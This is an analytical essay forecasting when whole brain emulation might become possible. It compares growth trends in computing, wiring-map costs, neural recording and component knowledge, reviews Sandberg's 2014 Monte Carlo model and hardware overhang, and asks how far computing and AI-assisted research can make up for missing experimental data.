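One objection is that a chip is too unlike a brain. A clock synchronizes a chip's parts, its transistors are nearly all alike, and losing one can stop the whole machine. Neurons come in thousands of types, which gives biologists clues about their functions, and a brain usually survives the loss of a single cell. Lueckmann and colleagues chose a simulated fish partly because of these differences. Another objection is that Jonas and Kording applied the standard analyses more or less one by one, whereas working scientists would have used the first results to design better experiments and might have got further.

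Enthusiasts had built the simulated chip by photographing a real 6502, tracing its wiring and combining the map with the known behaviour of a transistor. It ran the original games, so a wiring map and component knowledge were enough to emulate the chip, even though analyses of its activity failed to explain it. That failure suggests that understanding a whole system is hard, but emulation may not need such understanding. This is only limited encouragement for brain modellers, because the enthusiasts already knew how a transistor behaves, and nobody knows that for most types of neuron.

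### Why the scores do not yet give a growth rate

To calculate a growth rate, researchers need scores on the same test over many years. Worm models have progressed from crawling to zigzag crawling, and fly models from stable activity to feeding and grooming. These are real improvements, but researchers have no unit for measuring their size.

Even for one species, the tests can differ too much for their results to go on the same graph. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) gives an error below 0.02 for its model, compared with 0.027 for the video model, but its model predicted the probability of spikes one step ahead in recordings of other fish. *ZAPBench* could become a regular series, but it dates only from March 2025.

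Zanichelli and colleagues have rated brain models from 0 to 3 on each of ten features. Repeating the ratings every few years would show whether models were becoming more complete. But a model can include a feature such as neuromodulation and still get it wrong, so the ratings would not replace a test of predictions.

A useful series would also need an estimate of the best possible score. Brains are partly random, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and nobody knows how large they would be in *ZAPBench*. If B is the error of a simple baseline, M that of the model and C that of a perfect model, then the share of the possible improvement achieved so far is (B − M) / (B − C). With invented values of 0.030 for B and 0.027 for M, the model has achieved 30% of the possible improvement if C is 0.020, and 60% if C is 0.025. Researchers could estimate C by showing an animal the same thing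 many times and measuring how much its responses vary, but the *ZAPBench* recording contains too few repeats for that.

This share can never exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially, and its curve would flatten even if modellers were learning as fast as ever. The share still missing would be a better measure. If it fell from 80% to 40% and then to 20% in equal periods, it would have a constant halving time, which a forecaster could use much like a doubling time.

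The organisers would also have to separate the effect of new biological knowledge from that of faster computers. One way is to retrain old models on new computers. Suppose the best model of 2026 scores 30%, and the same model scores 40% when retrained on 2031 computers. If the best new model of 2031 scores 60%, faster computers account for 10 of the 30 points gained. The other 20 come from better software, more data and new knowledge. Modellers could divide those 20 points further by entering each model twice, with and without measurements such as wiring and receptor types.

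The worm would be the cheapest animal to start with. Its 2023 signal map already shows, for thousands of cases, what happens when a particular neuron fires. Each year, organisers could measure more pairs of neurons in new worms, keep the results secret until modellers had submitted predictions, and publish the scores. Because the scores would be noisy, it would probably take a decade or more to tell linear growth from exponential.

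## How to turn growth rates into an order of arrival

To put the inputs in order of arrival, a forecaster has to convert each growth rate into years remaining. For exponential growth, this is the doubling time multiplied by log<sub>2</sub> of the factor by which the input still has to grow.

For linear growth, the years left equal (1 − f) / p, where f is the fraction of the work already done and p is the fraction done each year. Hanson's 160-year wait came from this formula.

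The table below applies the exponential formula to a human brain. The starting point is the end of 2026, and the budget is $1 billion each for the computer and the wiring map.

| Input | Available now | Needed | Gap | Years to double (or for cost to halve) | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, spiking network | 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | None | 2 | 0 |
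| Computing, electrophysiology | 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s | 77-fold | 2 | 13 |
| Wiring map | $100 per neuron | 1.2 cents per neuron | 8,600-fold | 5.3 | 69 |
| Recording every neuron | 10,000 neurons | 86 billion neurons | 8.6-million-fold | 2.6 to 7.4 | 60 to 170 |
| Component knowledge | No agreed measure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For electrophysiology, computers have to become 77 times as fast for the same money, which takes 6.3 doublings, or about 13 years. The computing rows use the peak speed of AI chips, so the wait would be longer for a program that spends most of its time moving data.

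The wiring row takes both the starting cost per neuron and its rate of decline from the zebrafish series, which gives 69 years. In the series that ends with the mouse, a neuron costs about $1,000 and the cost halves only every 9.6 years, which would give 157 years. The starting cost and the rate have to come from the same series, because combining the mouse's cost with the zebrafish's rate gives 87 years, which fits neither series.

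The estimate in the recording row depends heavily on which trend continues. The Allen Institute says the number of neurons recorded at once in small animals has grown about 100-fold in 25 years, or one doubling every 3.8 years. At that rate, recording a whole human brain would take another 87 years. This row would be unnecessary if researchers learned to infer how neurons behave from their structure, but learning that would be part of the last row.

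The last row is blank because nobody has agreed how much component knowledge an emulation needs. Receptor counts, cell atlases and prediction scores each measure some of that knowledge, but even an exact growth rate would not give a date without an estimate of how much is still missing.

### When the order changes

In the first table, computing is ready before wiring at both levels of detail. The next table shows how much the assumptions must change to reverse that order.

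| Assumptions | Computing ready in | Wiring ready in | Later of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrophysiology, $1 billion for each | 13 years | 69 years | Wiring |
| Same, but mapping costs halve every 2 years | 13 years | 26 years | Wiring |
| Same as the first row, but $100 billion for the map | 13 years | 34 years | Wiring |
| $100 billion for the map, and mapping costs halve every 2 years | 13 years | 13 years | Tie |
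| $1 billion for each, and mapping costs halve every 9 months | 13 years | 10 years | Computing |
| Metabolome, $1 billion for each | 32 years | 69 years | Wiring |
| Metabolome, and mapping costs halve every 2 years | 32 years | 26 years | Computing |

With a budget of $1 billion for each, a map of the brain's wiring would be ready before a computer that could simulate the brain's electrophysiology only if the cost of mapping halved about once a year. That cost has never fallen so fast for long, although the forecast of $1 per neuron by 2030 implies that it will.

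At the metabolome level, wiring would be ready first if mapping costs halved at least every 2.5 years. The recent halving time is probably between 2 and 5.3 years, so the order is unclear.

A tenfold larger budget saves the time that a tenfold improvement would take, which is 6.6 years for computing and almost 18 for wiring. Extra money therefore brings the date forward more in the slower field. Sandberg and Bostrom expected money to help much less with neuroscience. A project can't buy an understanding of how a synapse works as easily as it can buy more microscopes or processors.

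For component knowledge, one can work backwards from the date when computing will be ready to find the share scientists would need today. Suppose the computer for an electrophysiological model will be ready in 12.5 years. To complete the knowledge by then, scientists must already have 94% of it if it grows by 5% of the total per decade, but only 42% if it doubles every ten years.

The computer for a metabolome model takes about 32 years to arrive, which lowers the required shares to 84% and 11%. These are shares of a different total, because a finer model requires different knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that finer models demand less understanding. If so, choosing a finer model delays the computer and reduces the knowledge needed, and both effects make computing more likely to arrive last.

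For a mouse, $1 billion already buys more than ten times the processing speed required at the roadmap's electrophysiology level, so processing speed is unlikely to be the last requirement met at that level.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Calculations like these give each input a single date, although every date is uncertain. Ignoring that uncertainty makes the combined forecast too early, because emulation isn't possible until the last input is ready. If computing, scanning and knowledge each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5%.

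Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, dealt with this by simulation. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. Sandberg set four conditions for emulating a human brain:

- Computers are powerful enough to run the brain at the required level of detail.
- A project has enough money to buy that computing power.
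- A scanner can image at least one whole human brain at that level.
- Neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a working model.

In each run, the first two conditions together give a date for hardware. Scanning and neuroscience each have their own date, and emulation arrives on the latest of the three.

| Quantity | How the model draws it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Bell curve centred near detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level | Opinions at the 2007 workshop |
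| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely | Judgement |
| Computing speed per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random resamples of past data | Measured trend |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Some time in the next 30 years | Judgement |
| Time from that start to a successful scan | Bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, with negative values made positive | Comparison with the Human Genome Project |
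| Time from that start to sufficient neuroscience | A broader distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years | Judgement |

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios using Koh and Magee's data on computer performance. He also tried an older dataset from the economist William Nordhaus, and then replaced the S-shaped curves with exponential ones.

| Result | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data | Exponential curves |
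|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Computing never becomes sufficient | 20% | 51% | 0% |
| Hardware comes last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neuroscience comes last | 35% | 51% | Less often |
| Scanning comes last | 8% | 17% | Less often |

Other forecasters sometimes quote the median without saying that it assumes emulation eventually arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a 50% chance of emulation by 2064 and attributes this figure to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from Sandberg's later model. Including the 20% of scenarios in which emulation never arrives lowers the chance by 2064 to 40%.

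The same omission explains most of the difference between the first two columns, which makes it look as if changing the computing data made neuroscience the most common obstacle. The percentages for what comes last must exclude the scenarios that never arrive, at least with the Nordhaus data, because computing never becomes sufficient in 51% of runs but hardware comes last in only 32%.

If the first column works the same way, we can put the failed runs back and count them as limited by hardware. Hardware is then the obstacle in 65% of all runs with the Koh and Magee data and 67% with the Nordhaus data, while neuroscience comes last in 28% and 25%, respectively. The two datasets therefore give similar results, and hardware is the main obstacle in both.

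That result depends on the S-shaped curves, in which computing stops improving at some point. Sandberg chose them because physical limits must eventually slow progress, but past data provide little evidence of where it will stop. The median speed per dollar in 2100 is about 60 billion times as high with the Koh and Magee data as with the Nordhaus data, if one addition counts as one instruction.

Even within the first dataset, the middle 90% of curves span 37 powers of ten in 2100. At the top of that range, a dollar buys 3 × 10<sup>52</sup> instructions a second. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second for a one-kilogram computer that uses single atoms as bits, so a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such computers.

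Exponential curves delay the median by 51 years, even though they have no ceiling, because they follow the slower long-run trend and miss the faster improvement after 2000 that the S-shaped curves capture. Starting from current prices and assuming a two-year doubling time, about $32 million, the middle of Sandberg's budget range, would buy an electrophysiological computer in about 2049. The exponential version therefore probably greatly underestimated how fast hardware would improve.

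### Why the model can't confirm the claim

Sandberg used a measured trend for only one input, computing. For neuroscience he used a broad guess, because he doubted that anyone could estimate progress on such an open-ended problem. A forecaster would want to compare this problem with similar projects, but scientists will learn which projects are similar too late for the comparison to help.

A simplified version shows how much the guess matters. Suppose research starts in 2030, scanning succeeds early, and the computers are ready in 2060. The time neuroscience takes is the absolute value of a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Neuroscience then comes last in 5% of runs if the curve's standard deviation is 15 years, 32% if it is 30 years, and 62% if it is 60 years, even though the facts about the brain are the same in each case.

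The model therefore can't show that knowledge of the brain grows more slowly than computing power. Sandberg described the results as largely a combination of "the author's own guesses". The model is still useful for seeing what follows from a given set of guesses, and anyone who disagrees with a guess can substitute their own.

I would replace the scanning guess first.

Sandberg assumed scanning would take about a decade from the start of serious research and, as he acknowledges, set no limit on its budget. If the long-run trend continues, the cost of mapping a human brain's wiring will not fall to $1 billion until about 2095. With a $1 billion limit, scanning would probably arrive last in far more than 8% of scenarios. He also suggested modelling how scanning and neuroscience might speed each other up, which could bring both dates forward.

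A survey of neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?*, gives later dates than the model. The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. These are opinions about a technology nobody has built. A human brain needs about 1,000 times as much computing as a mouse brain, an increase that takes 20 years at a two-year doubling time. It also has about 1,200 times as many neurons to map, an increase that takes 54 years at the long-run rate. The respondents' 60-year gap between mouse and human is closer to the mapping figure, although they may not have reasoned that way.

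### Estimates of hardware overhang

If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers keep improving in the meantime. Sandberg measured the resulting hardware overhang as the number of human emulations that can be run in real time for $1 million when the first one arrives.

When hardware comes last, this number is between 0.001 and 1, because the project has just spent between $1 million and $1 billion on a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, it can be far larger. The densest half of the scenarios stay below 1,000, but the most extreme quarter reach several billion and the most extreme tenth reach 10<sup>16</sup>. The Nordhaus data give similar typical values and a less extreme tail.

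The largest overhangs occur when the brain is simple to model and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. Running 10<sup>16</sup> spiking models for $1 million would require 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, compared with about 10<sup>11</sup> now. At a two-year doubling time, that is more than 110 years away. The assumptions needed for an overhang below 1,000 are much less unusual. If a project needed $1 million when computing first became sufficient, a 20-year wait from then would produce an overhang of about 1,000.

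### Technologies left out of the forecast

Sandberg's model has three dates, but an emulation project depends on many more technologies. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts cover only a fraction of these technologies, and that the rest may include bottlenecks that develop slowly and would hold up the whole project.

Leaving out a necessary technology can make a forecast too early but never too late, because emulation isn't possible until all of them are ready. Suppose a project needs ten technologies, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready by 2060. The chance that all ten are ready by then is 35%. A forecaster who considered only three of them would estimate 73%.

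Sandberg's model has at least two such omissions. He left out memory because he expected computers to have enough of it long before they were fast enough, although memory now limits mammal-sized simulations more than arithmetic does. He also left out the cost of energy. In a separate calculation in the same paper, most first emulations used far more power than a living brain, and some used more than the world's current electricity production.

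Alstott also found that forecasters can identify bottlenecks even when their forecasts are noisy. This is plausible when one technology is far behind the others. If nine technologies should be ready around 2050 and the tenth around 2090, errors of 15 years in every date would still leave the tenth last. But if the last two were expected in 2060 and 2065, errors of that size could easily reverse their order.

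Finding the bottleneck early also shows where extra work would help. In the first case, only finishing the tenth sooner would bring emulation forward, and finishing it ten years sooner would bring emulation forward by ten years.

Sandberg and Bostrom had been less worried about bottlenecks. They thought the technologies could develop side by side, each encouraging progress in the others, and saw none that had to come first. But they warned that slow progress in one area could hold back the rest. They found it hardest to forecast areas with little demand outside emulation, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks. Those areas are good places to look for the bottlenecks Alstott describes, since a technology without a measured trend is easy to leave out of a calculation.

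### Why the expected bottleneck changed

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if researchers pursued emulation successfully, the most likely constraints would be computing power for running a brain in real time and money for large scanning facilities. They expected models of neurons to improve more or less as usual, though they called for a research push on inferring function from images. By contrast, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

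Some of this change reflects new evidence. Supercomputers are far faster than in 2008, and researchers now run models that they could not have run then. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that improving it will take much more data. He co-wrote the 2025 report, so his view is informed but not independent of it.

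The growth rates support the same conclusion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that the capacity to acquire brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, while computing power grows 32-fold per decade if it doubles every two years. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the difficulty of interpreting images limited scan analysis more than a shortage of images did. Automatic tracing software has since improved enormously and removed much of that obstacle.

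But the two reports also address different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom were looking ahead to simulating a human brain in real time. The 2025 report is mostly about what limits today's models, and the best of those are of worms, flies and fish, whose brains take little computing power to simulate. Both answers could be right, because a lack of data can limit fly models now even if computing power is what later limits a human model.

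They also assumed different amounts of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain requires about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, using neurons with at most five compartments. The roadmap's electrophysiological model has about 10,000 compartments per neuron and needs 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s for a mouse. The simpler model needs 100,000 times less computing power, which makes computing look like much less of a bottleneck, but no experiment has yet shown that five compartments are enough.

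Part of the change is only in terminology. Scanning facilities produce data, so the funding for scanning that worried Sandberg and Bostrom falls under what the 2025 report calls "experimental data". The emphasis on recordings, molecular labels and experiments that stimulate chosen neurons is new, and a larger scanning facility alone would not supply any of these.

For small animals, the evidence supports the change, because computers can run the models but the measurements are missing. For a human brain, the change comes more from the question asked and the level of detail assumed than from the evidence, and some experts still see computing as a constraint. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, lists computing resources and hardware as constraints on emulation, alongside scanning. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone ask whether the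 brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge now that supercomputers are nearing human scale.

A shortage of data is also different from a shortage of component knowledge. The fruit fly could help separate the two, since researchers already have its wiring diagram and enough computing power to model it. If they measured how each type of fly neuron responds and the model then worked, data was what had been missing. If the model still failed, they would probably be missing a rule for how the parts behave or change.

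## How far computing power can replace or speed up knowledge

Faster computers can make up for some gaps in knowledge of the brain and help neuroscientists fill others. Forecasters usually project growth in computing and in knowledge separately, as if neither affected the other. A modeller can simulate the brain in finer detail and so rely less on theories of what its parts do, or can have a computer find values that nobody has measured. AI programs can also take over some of the research. All of these methods still depend on measurements of real tissue.

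### Trading understanding for computing

According to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, finer models need less understanding but far more computing power. At level 4, the spiking network, modellers must supply a rule for when each type of neuron fires. At level 5, the model calculates this from the neuron's ion channels. A level 4 model also needs a rule for how synapses strengthen and weaken, but at level 6 at least some of these changes should follow from the chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the first emulations might have to be finer than later ones, because researchers would not yet know which details they could leave out.

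| Level | Changing quantities the model tracks | Computing speed, compared with level 4 | When $1 billion buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | Now |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10,000 times | In 13 years |
| 6. Metabolome | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10 million times | In 32 years |

A ten-million-fold increase in speed takes just over 23 doublings, or about 47 years if each takes two years. The wait for level 6 is shorter because $1 billion already buys about 130 times the speed that level 4 requires.

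If component knowledge doubles every ten years, it will grow about ninefold in 32 years. So choosing level 6 would make emulation possible sooner only if level 4 requires more than nine times today's component knowledge and level 6 requires less knowledge than level 4.

The second condition is doubtful. The roadmap's argument works best for the most detailed models. Physicists understand the basic mechanics of molecules well, so a level 10 model would need few new rules, but it would need the type, position and velocity of about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules. A level 6 model would need many rules that nobody can yet calculate from physics, so biologists have to measure how quickly each kind of channel opens and how fast each reaction runs. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves note that detailed models often have many free parameters, which are values the modeller has to set.

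Some of those values apply throughout the brain. Once biologists have measured how a kind of channel behaves, modellers can reuse the result wherever that channel occurs. Concentrations are harder because they differ between synapses, and some of those differences probably store what the animal has learned. Modellers can use physics to predict how a synapse's chemistry will change, but only from a measured starting point. Electron microscopes can't provide that measurement, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, because they reveal so little about a synapse's molecules.

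Moving to a finer level therefore replaces a shortage of theory with a shortage of measurements. That would be a good exchange if scanning were improving quickly and theory were stuck, but a poor one if adequate scanning was already going to be the last requirement met.

Computing could also help show which details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing simpler models against a very detailed "gold standard" model instead of against tissue. These tests would need no more animals, but the detailed model would have to match real tissue first.

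### Finding unknown values by gradient descent

Modellers often know that two neurons are connected but not how strongly. They can find a value for the strength by gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the model's error.

Suppose a neuron's response equals w times its input, and an experimenter measures a response of 6 to an input of 2. If the first guess is w = 1, the predicted response is 2, and the squared error, E = (2w − 6)<sup>2</sup>, is 16. The slope of the error is dE/dw = 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1, so increasing w will reduce the error. The program subtracts a small multiple of the slope from w. If the multiple is 0.1, w becomes 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, then 2.92, and keeps approaching the correct value of 3.

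Software can do this for millions of values at once, and a faster computer allows more values and more steps. The error can come from recordings or from how badly the model performs a task that biologists believe the real circuit performs.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used this second approach to model the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the wiring from electron microscopy and the signs of the connections from data on neurotransmitters and receptors. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, and a connection's strength was proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown values, compared with more than a million without the wiring map.

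The team trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best-performing ones with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly respond more strongly when a scene brightens and others when it darkens. Biologists already knew this preference for 32 of the cell types, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all of them. The models also correctly identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, that detect the direction of motion.

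Models with the right wiring but random values also predicted responses to brightening and darkening well, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The signs of the connections apparently determine most of those responses. Direction is the better test, since the random models predicted it poorly. Models built only from data on which types of cell connect, without the wiring of individual neurons, also made poor predictions.

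But training on the task did not single out the right model. One type of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 trained models, the neuron responded to upward motion in one group, responded to downward motion in a second, and had no preferred direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the second group's error was less than half a percent higher than the first's.

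One measurement of that neuron would have been enough to choose between the models. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the models that predicted its direction correctly also predicted the correct responses in two types of neuron that feed into it. Computing did replace some experiments here, since one recording was enough to determine the responses of all three types of neuron.

The method may work less well elsewhere in the brain. To test when it succeeds, the team built artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then tried to recover the activity of their units from the wiring alone. With 10% of the possible connections present, the typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85. It fell to 0.38 with 80% present, although adding rough estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9 in every case. Real brains have sparse wiring, which is encouraging. But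 the fly team knew what their circuit was for from decades of research on fly vision, and for many circuits nobody could write down the task. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators.

### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

With enough recordings, modellers can predict neural activity without knowing how the neurons are wired or what task they perform. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on a large, varied dataset and then adapt to new uses. The team trained their model's shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts specific to that animal, such as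 those that account for its eye position and each neuron's contribution.

Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and the recordings, divided by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the recordings. If noise limited a perfect model to 0.8 and the actual model reached 0.52, its score would be 0.65.

| Test on new mice | With the shared core | Trained on one mouse only |
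|---|---|---|
| Recording needed to score above 0.65 on new videos | Less than 30 minutes | More than 60 minutes |
| Recording needed to score above 0.55 on drifting striped patterns | 16 minutes | More than an hour |
| Score in a mouse whose wiring was later mapped | 0.58 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.65 |

The striped patterns are the most interesting of these tests because the training videos contained nothing like them. Needing less recording time is also valuable, because an experimenter can record a mouse only until its attention wanders or the equipment drifts. Mapping the mouse's wiring then destroys the tissue, but researchers can still show new images to the model.

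Sharing data between animals helped the mouse model, whereas training on other fish had not helped the zebrafish video model. The difference could be due to the animals, the recordings or the design of the models. The mouse model's inputs also included what the mice were seeing, while the zebrafish video model used only past activity.

Squaring the score of 0.65 gives about 0.42, so the model accounts for only roughly 42% of the variation that a perfect model could predict. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset, and less to changes in the model's design. Computing made the extra recordings more useful but did not remove the need for them.

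The core is an artificial network whose units don't correspond to neurons in the mouse, so in the roadmap's terms this is a simulation of visual cortex rather than an emulation. The model covers only excitatory neurons, in mice that were watching a screen with their heads held still. Using only the weights fitted to each neuron, a simple classifier could pick the neuron's type out of 11 with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. This gives a clue to a cell's identity, but is far too inaccurate to set the cell's parameters in an emulation.

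### Why several models can fit the same recordings

Suppose a neuron's response depends on how much transmitter the previous cell releases, multiplied by how sensitive its own receptors are. An experimenter measures a response of 12. The release could be 3 and the sensitivity 4, or the release could be 2 and the sensitivity 6. Gradient descent will find a pair whose product is 12, but recording the same response a thousand more times will not show whether that pair is the right one.

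An intervention can distinguish the two cases. If the experimenter applies one unit of transmitter directly to the receptors, the response will be 4 in the first case and 6 in the second.

The difference matters even if both models match every recording so far, because they may respond differently to a change. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), a study of circuits that produce rhythms, notes that neurons with very different properties can behave alike on their own and then react unpredictably to the same disturbance. A brain constantly disturbs its own neurons this way, for instance by releasing neuromodulators as an animal wakes up. An emulation with the wrong values for its neurons' properties could work well until such a disturbance occurs.

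Some of the ambiguity may come from the biology rather than from the fitting. *Statistical data assimilation for estimating electrophysiology simultaneously with connectivity* (2017) raises the possibility that living networks have several sets of values that produce the same activity, because a neuron can adjust one property to compensate for a change in another. It suggests looking for rules that all the working sets obey. Any one of those sets might be enough to emulate a typical mouse, but emulating a particular mouse would probably require that mouse's own set, at least if the emulation has to respond to drugs or stress as the mouse would.

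Recording more neurons helps less than one might expect. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, pointed out that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons. Recording twice as many neurons therefore gives twice as many measurements but four times as many possible connections to estimate, unless a wiring map has already ruled most of them out.

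A map of the brain's wiring may reduce the number of recordings researchers need. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work showing that wiring alone often permits many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can show which one is correct. Researchers could then choose the most informative interventions. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining the fly's wiring with experiments that stimulate chosen neurons, to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the others. Its analysis suggests that the fly's brain contains many small circuits that hardly affect neurons outside them. If so, researchers could test them more or less separately, which would save a great deal of work. This conclusion comes from a model of the wiring, and experiments still have to confirm it.

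Kording expected cheaper experiments to shift the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. This has not happened yet for emulation, because the models still do not have enough data.

### What protein structure prediction replaced

The best example of computing replacing experiments in biology is predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can bind to. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) reports that finding one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and its database has 200 million predicted structures available for free.

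At $100,000 each, those structures would have cost $20 trillion. That figure greatly overstates the saving, because nobody would have paid for most of them, but no laboratory programme could have produced anywhere near that many structures.

AlphaFold could learn to do this because biologists had spent decades determining structures by experiment and depositing them in a public archive in a standard format. It could train on more than 100,000 structures, which would have cost over $10 billion to determine at the same price. Neuroscience has no comparable archive of the structure, molecular contents and measured behaviour of individual synapses, so a similar program for synapses would have little to learn from.

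Predicted structures help with component knowledge, for example by suggesting which molecules might fit an orphan receptor, but they leave most of a living synapse unknown. A structure is much the same for every copy of a protein, while the strength of a synapse depends on how many copies of each receptor it has, where they sit and how other molecules have modified them. All of this can change within minutes as an animal learns. A silent synapse, for example, lacks one type of receptor, and knowing that receptor's exact shape would not reveal its absence.

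Researchers cannot tell from a protein's structure how fast a channel works or how a receptor affects the cell around it. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check its predicted function.

### AI and the pace of research

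In neuroscience, AI has so far helped most with analyzing images and recordings. It traces neurons through microscope images far faster than people can, and Google's system for writing scientific software produced better forecasts of zebrafish activity within months of the forecasting benchmark's release. These gains are large, but they come after someone has prepared an animal and collected the data.

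Surveys of science as a whole show the same pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about a quarter.

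A scientist who works 45 hours a week and saves seven does the same work in 38, a speed-up of about 18%. That would shorten a ten-year doubling time for knowledge to about eight and a half years. The real speed-up may be smaller, because the respondents came from online panels, where frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. Hall also reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking the AI's output.

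Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's requests. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who had signed up for ChatGPT are not a neutral sample.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and estimated how much AI could speed up research. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and would rise as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI did everything except physical work. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts, and both fields involve very little physical work. Neuroscience involves a lot of it, and the same analysis found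 that scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks where AI is least capable, which include most physical ones.

### Whether AI will close the gap

Some developers expect a much larger effect. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes the head of FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, as predicting that AI will "massively accelerate the pace of science". FutureHouse's system Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, and early users of a newer system, Kosmos, estimate that it does six months of research in a day. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. Some observers objected to crediting the discovery to the AI, but who gets the credit matters little for the pace of research.

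The opposing view is based on how long laboratory work takes. The mice in the visual cortex study were between two and four months old, and each had at least five days to recover from surgery before the experimenters recorded from it. Faster analysis doesn't shorten the time needed for mice to grow and recover, or to prepare and image tissue for a wiring map. Robots might shorten this work, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that they can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

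Suppose experiments take 60% of the time in a neuroscience project, and planning, analysis and writing take the other 40%. If AI made planning, analysis and writing ten times as fast, the project would take 64% as long as before. If they took no time, it would still take 60% as long. A ten-year doubling time for knowledge would then fall to six years, still three times as long as the doubling time for computing power.

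The calculation assumes that scientists still need the same number of experiments. The optimists' best argument is that computers could reduce that number. Suppose 1,024 sets of values all fit the existing recordings of a circuit. If each experiment rules out a tenth of the remaining sets, it would take about 66 experiments to get down to one. If a computer could find experiments that each rule out half, ten would be enough. A laboratory working at the same speed would then finish in less than a sixth of the time. Combined with instant analysis, this would reduce the ten-year doubling time to about 11 months, and knowledge would grow faster than computing power.

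Nobody has measured how many experiments AI can save in neuroscience, so the figure could be anywhere between these two. In the fly model, one recording determined the responses of three types of neuron, which suggests that the saving could be substantial in a well-mapped circuit.

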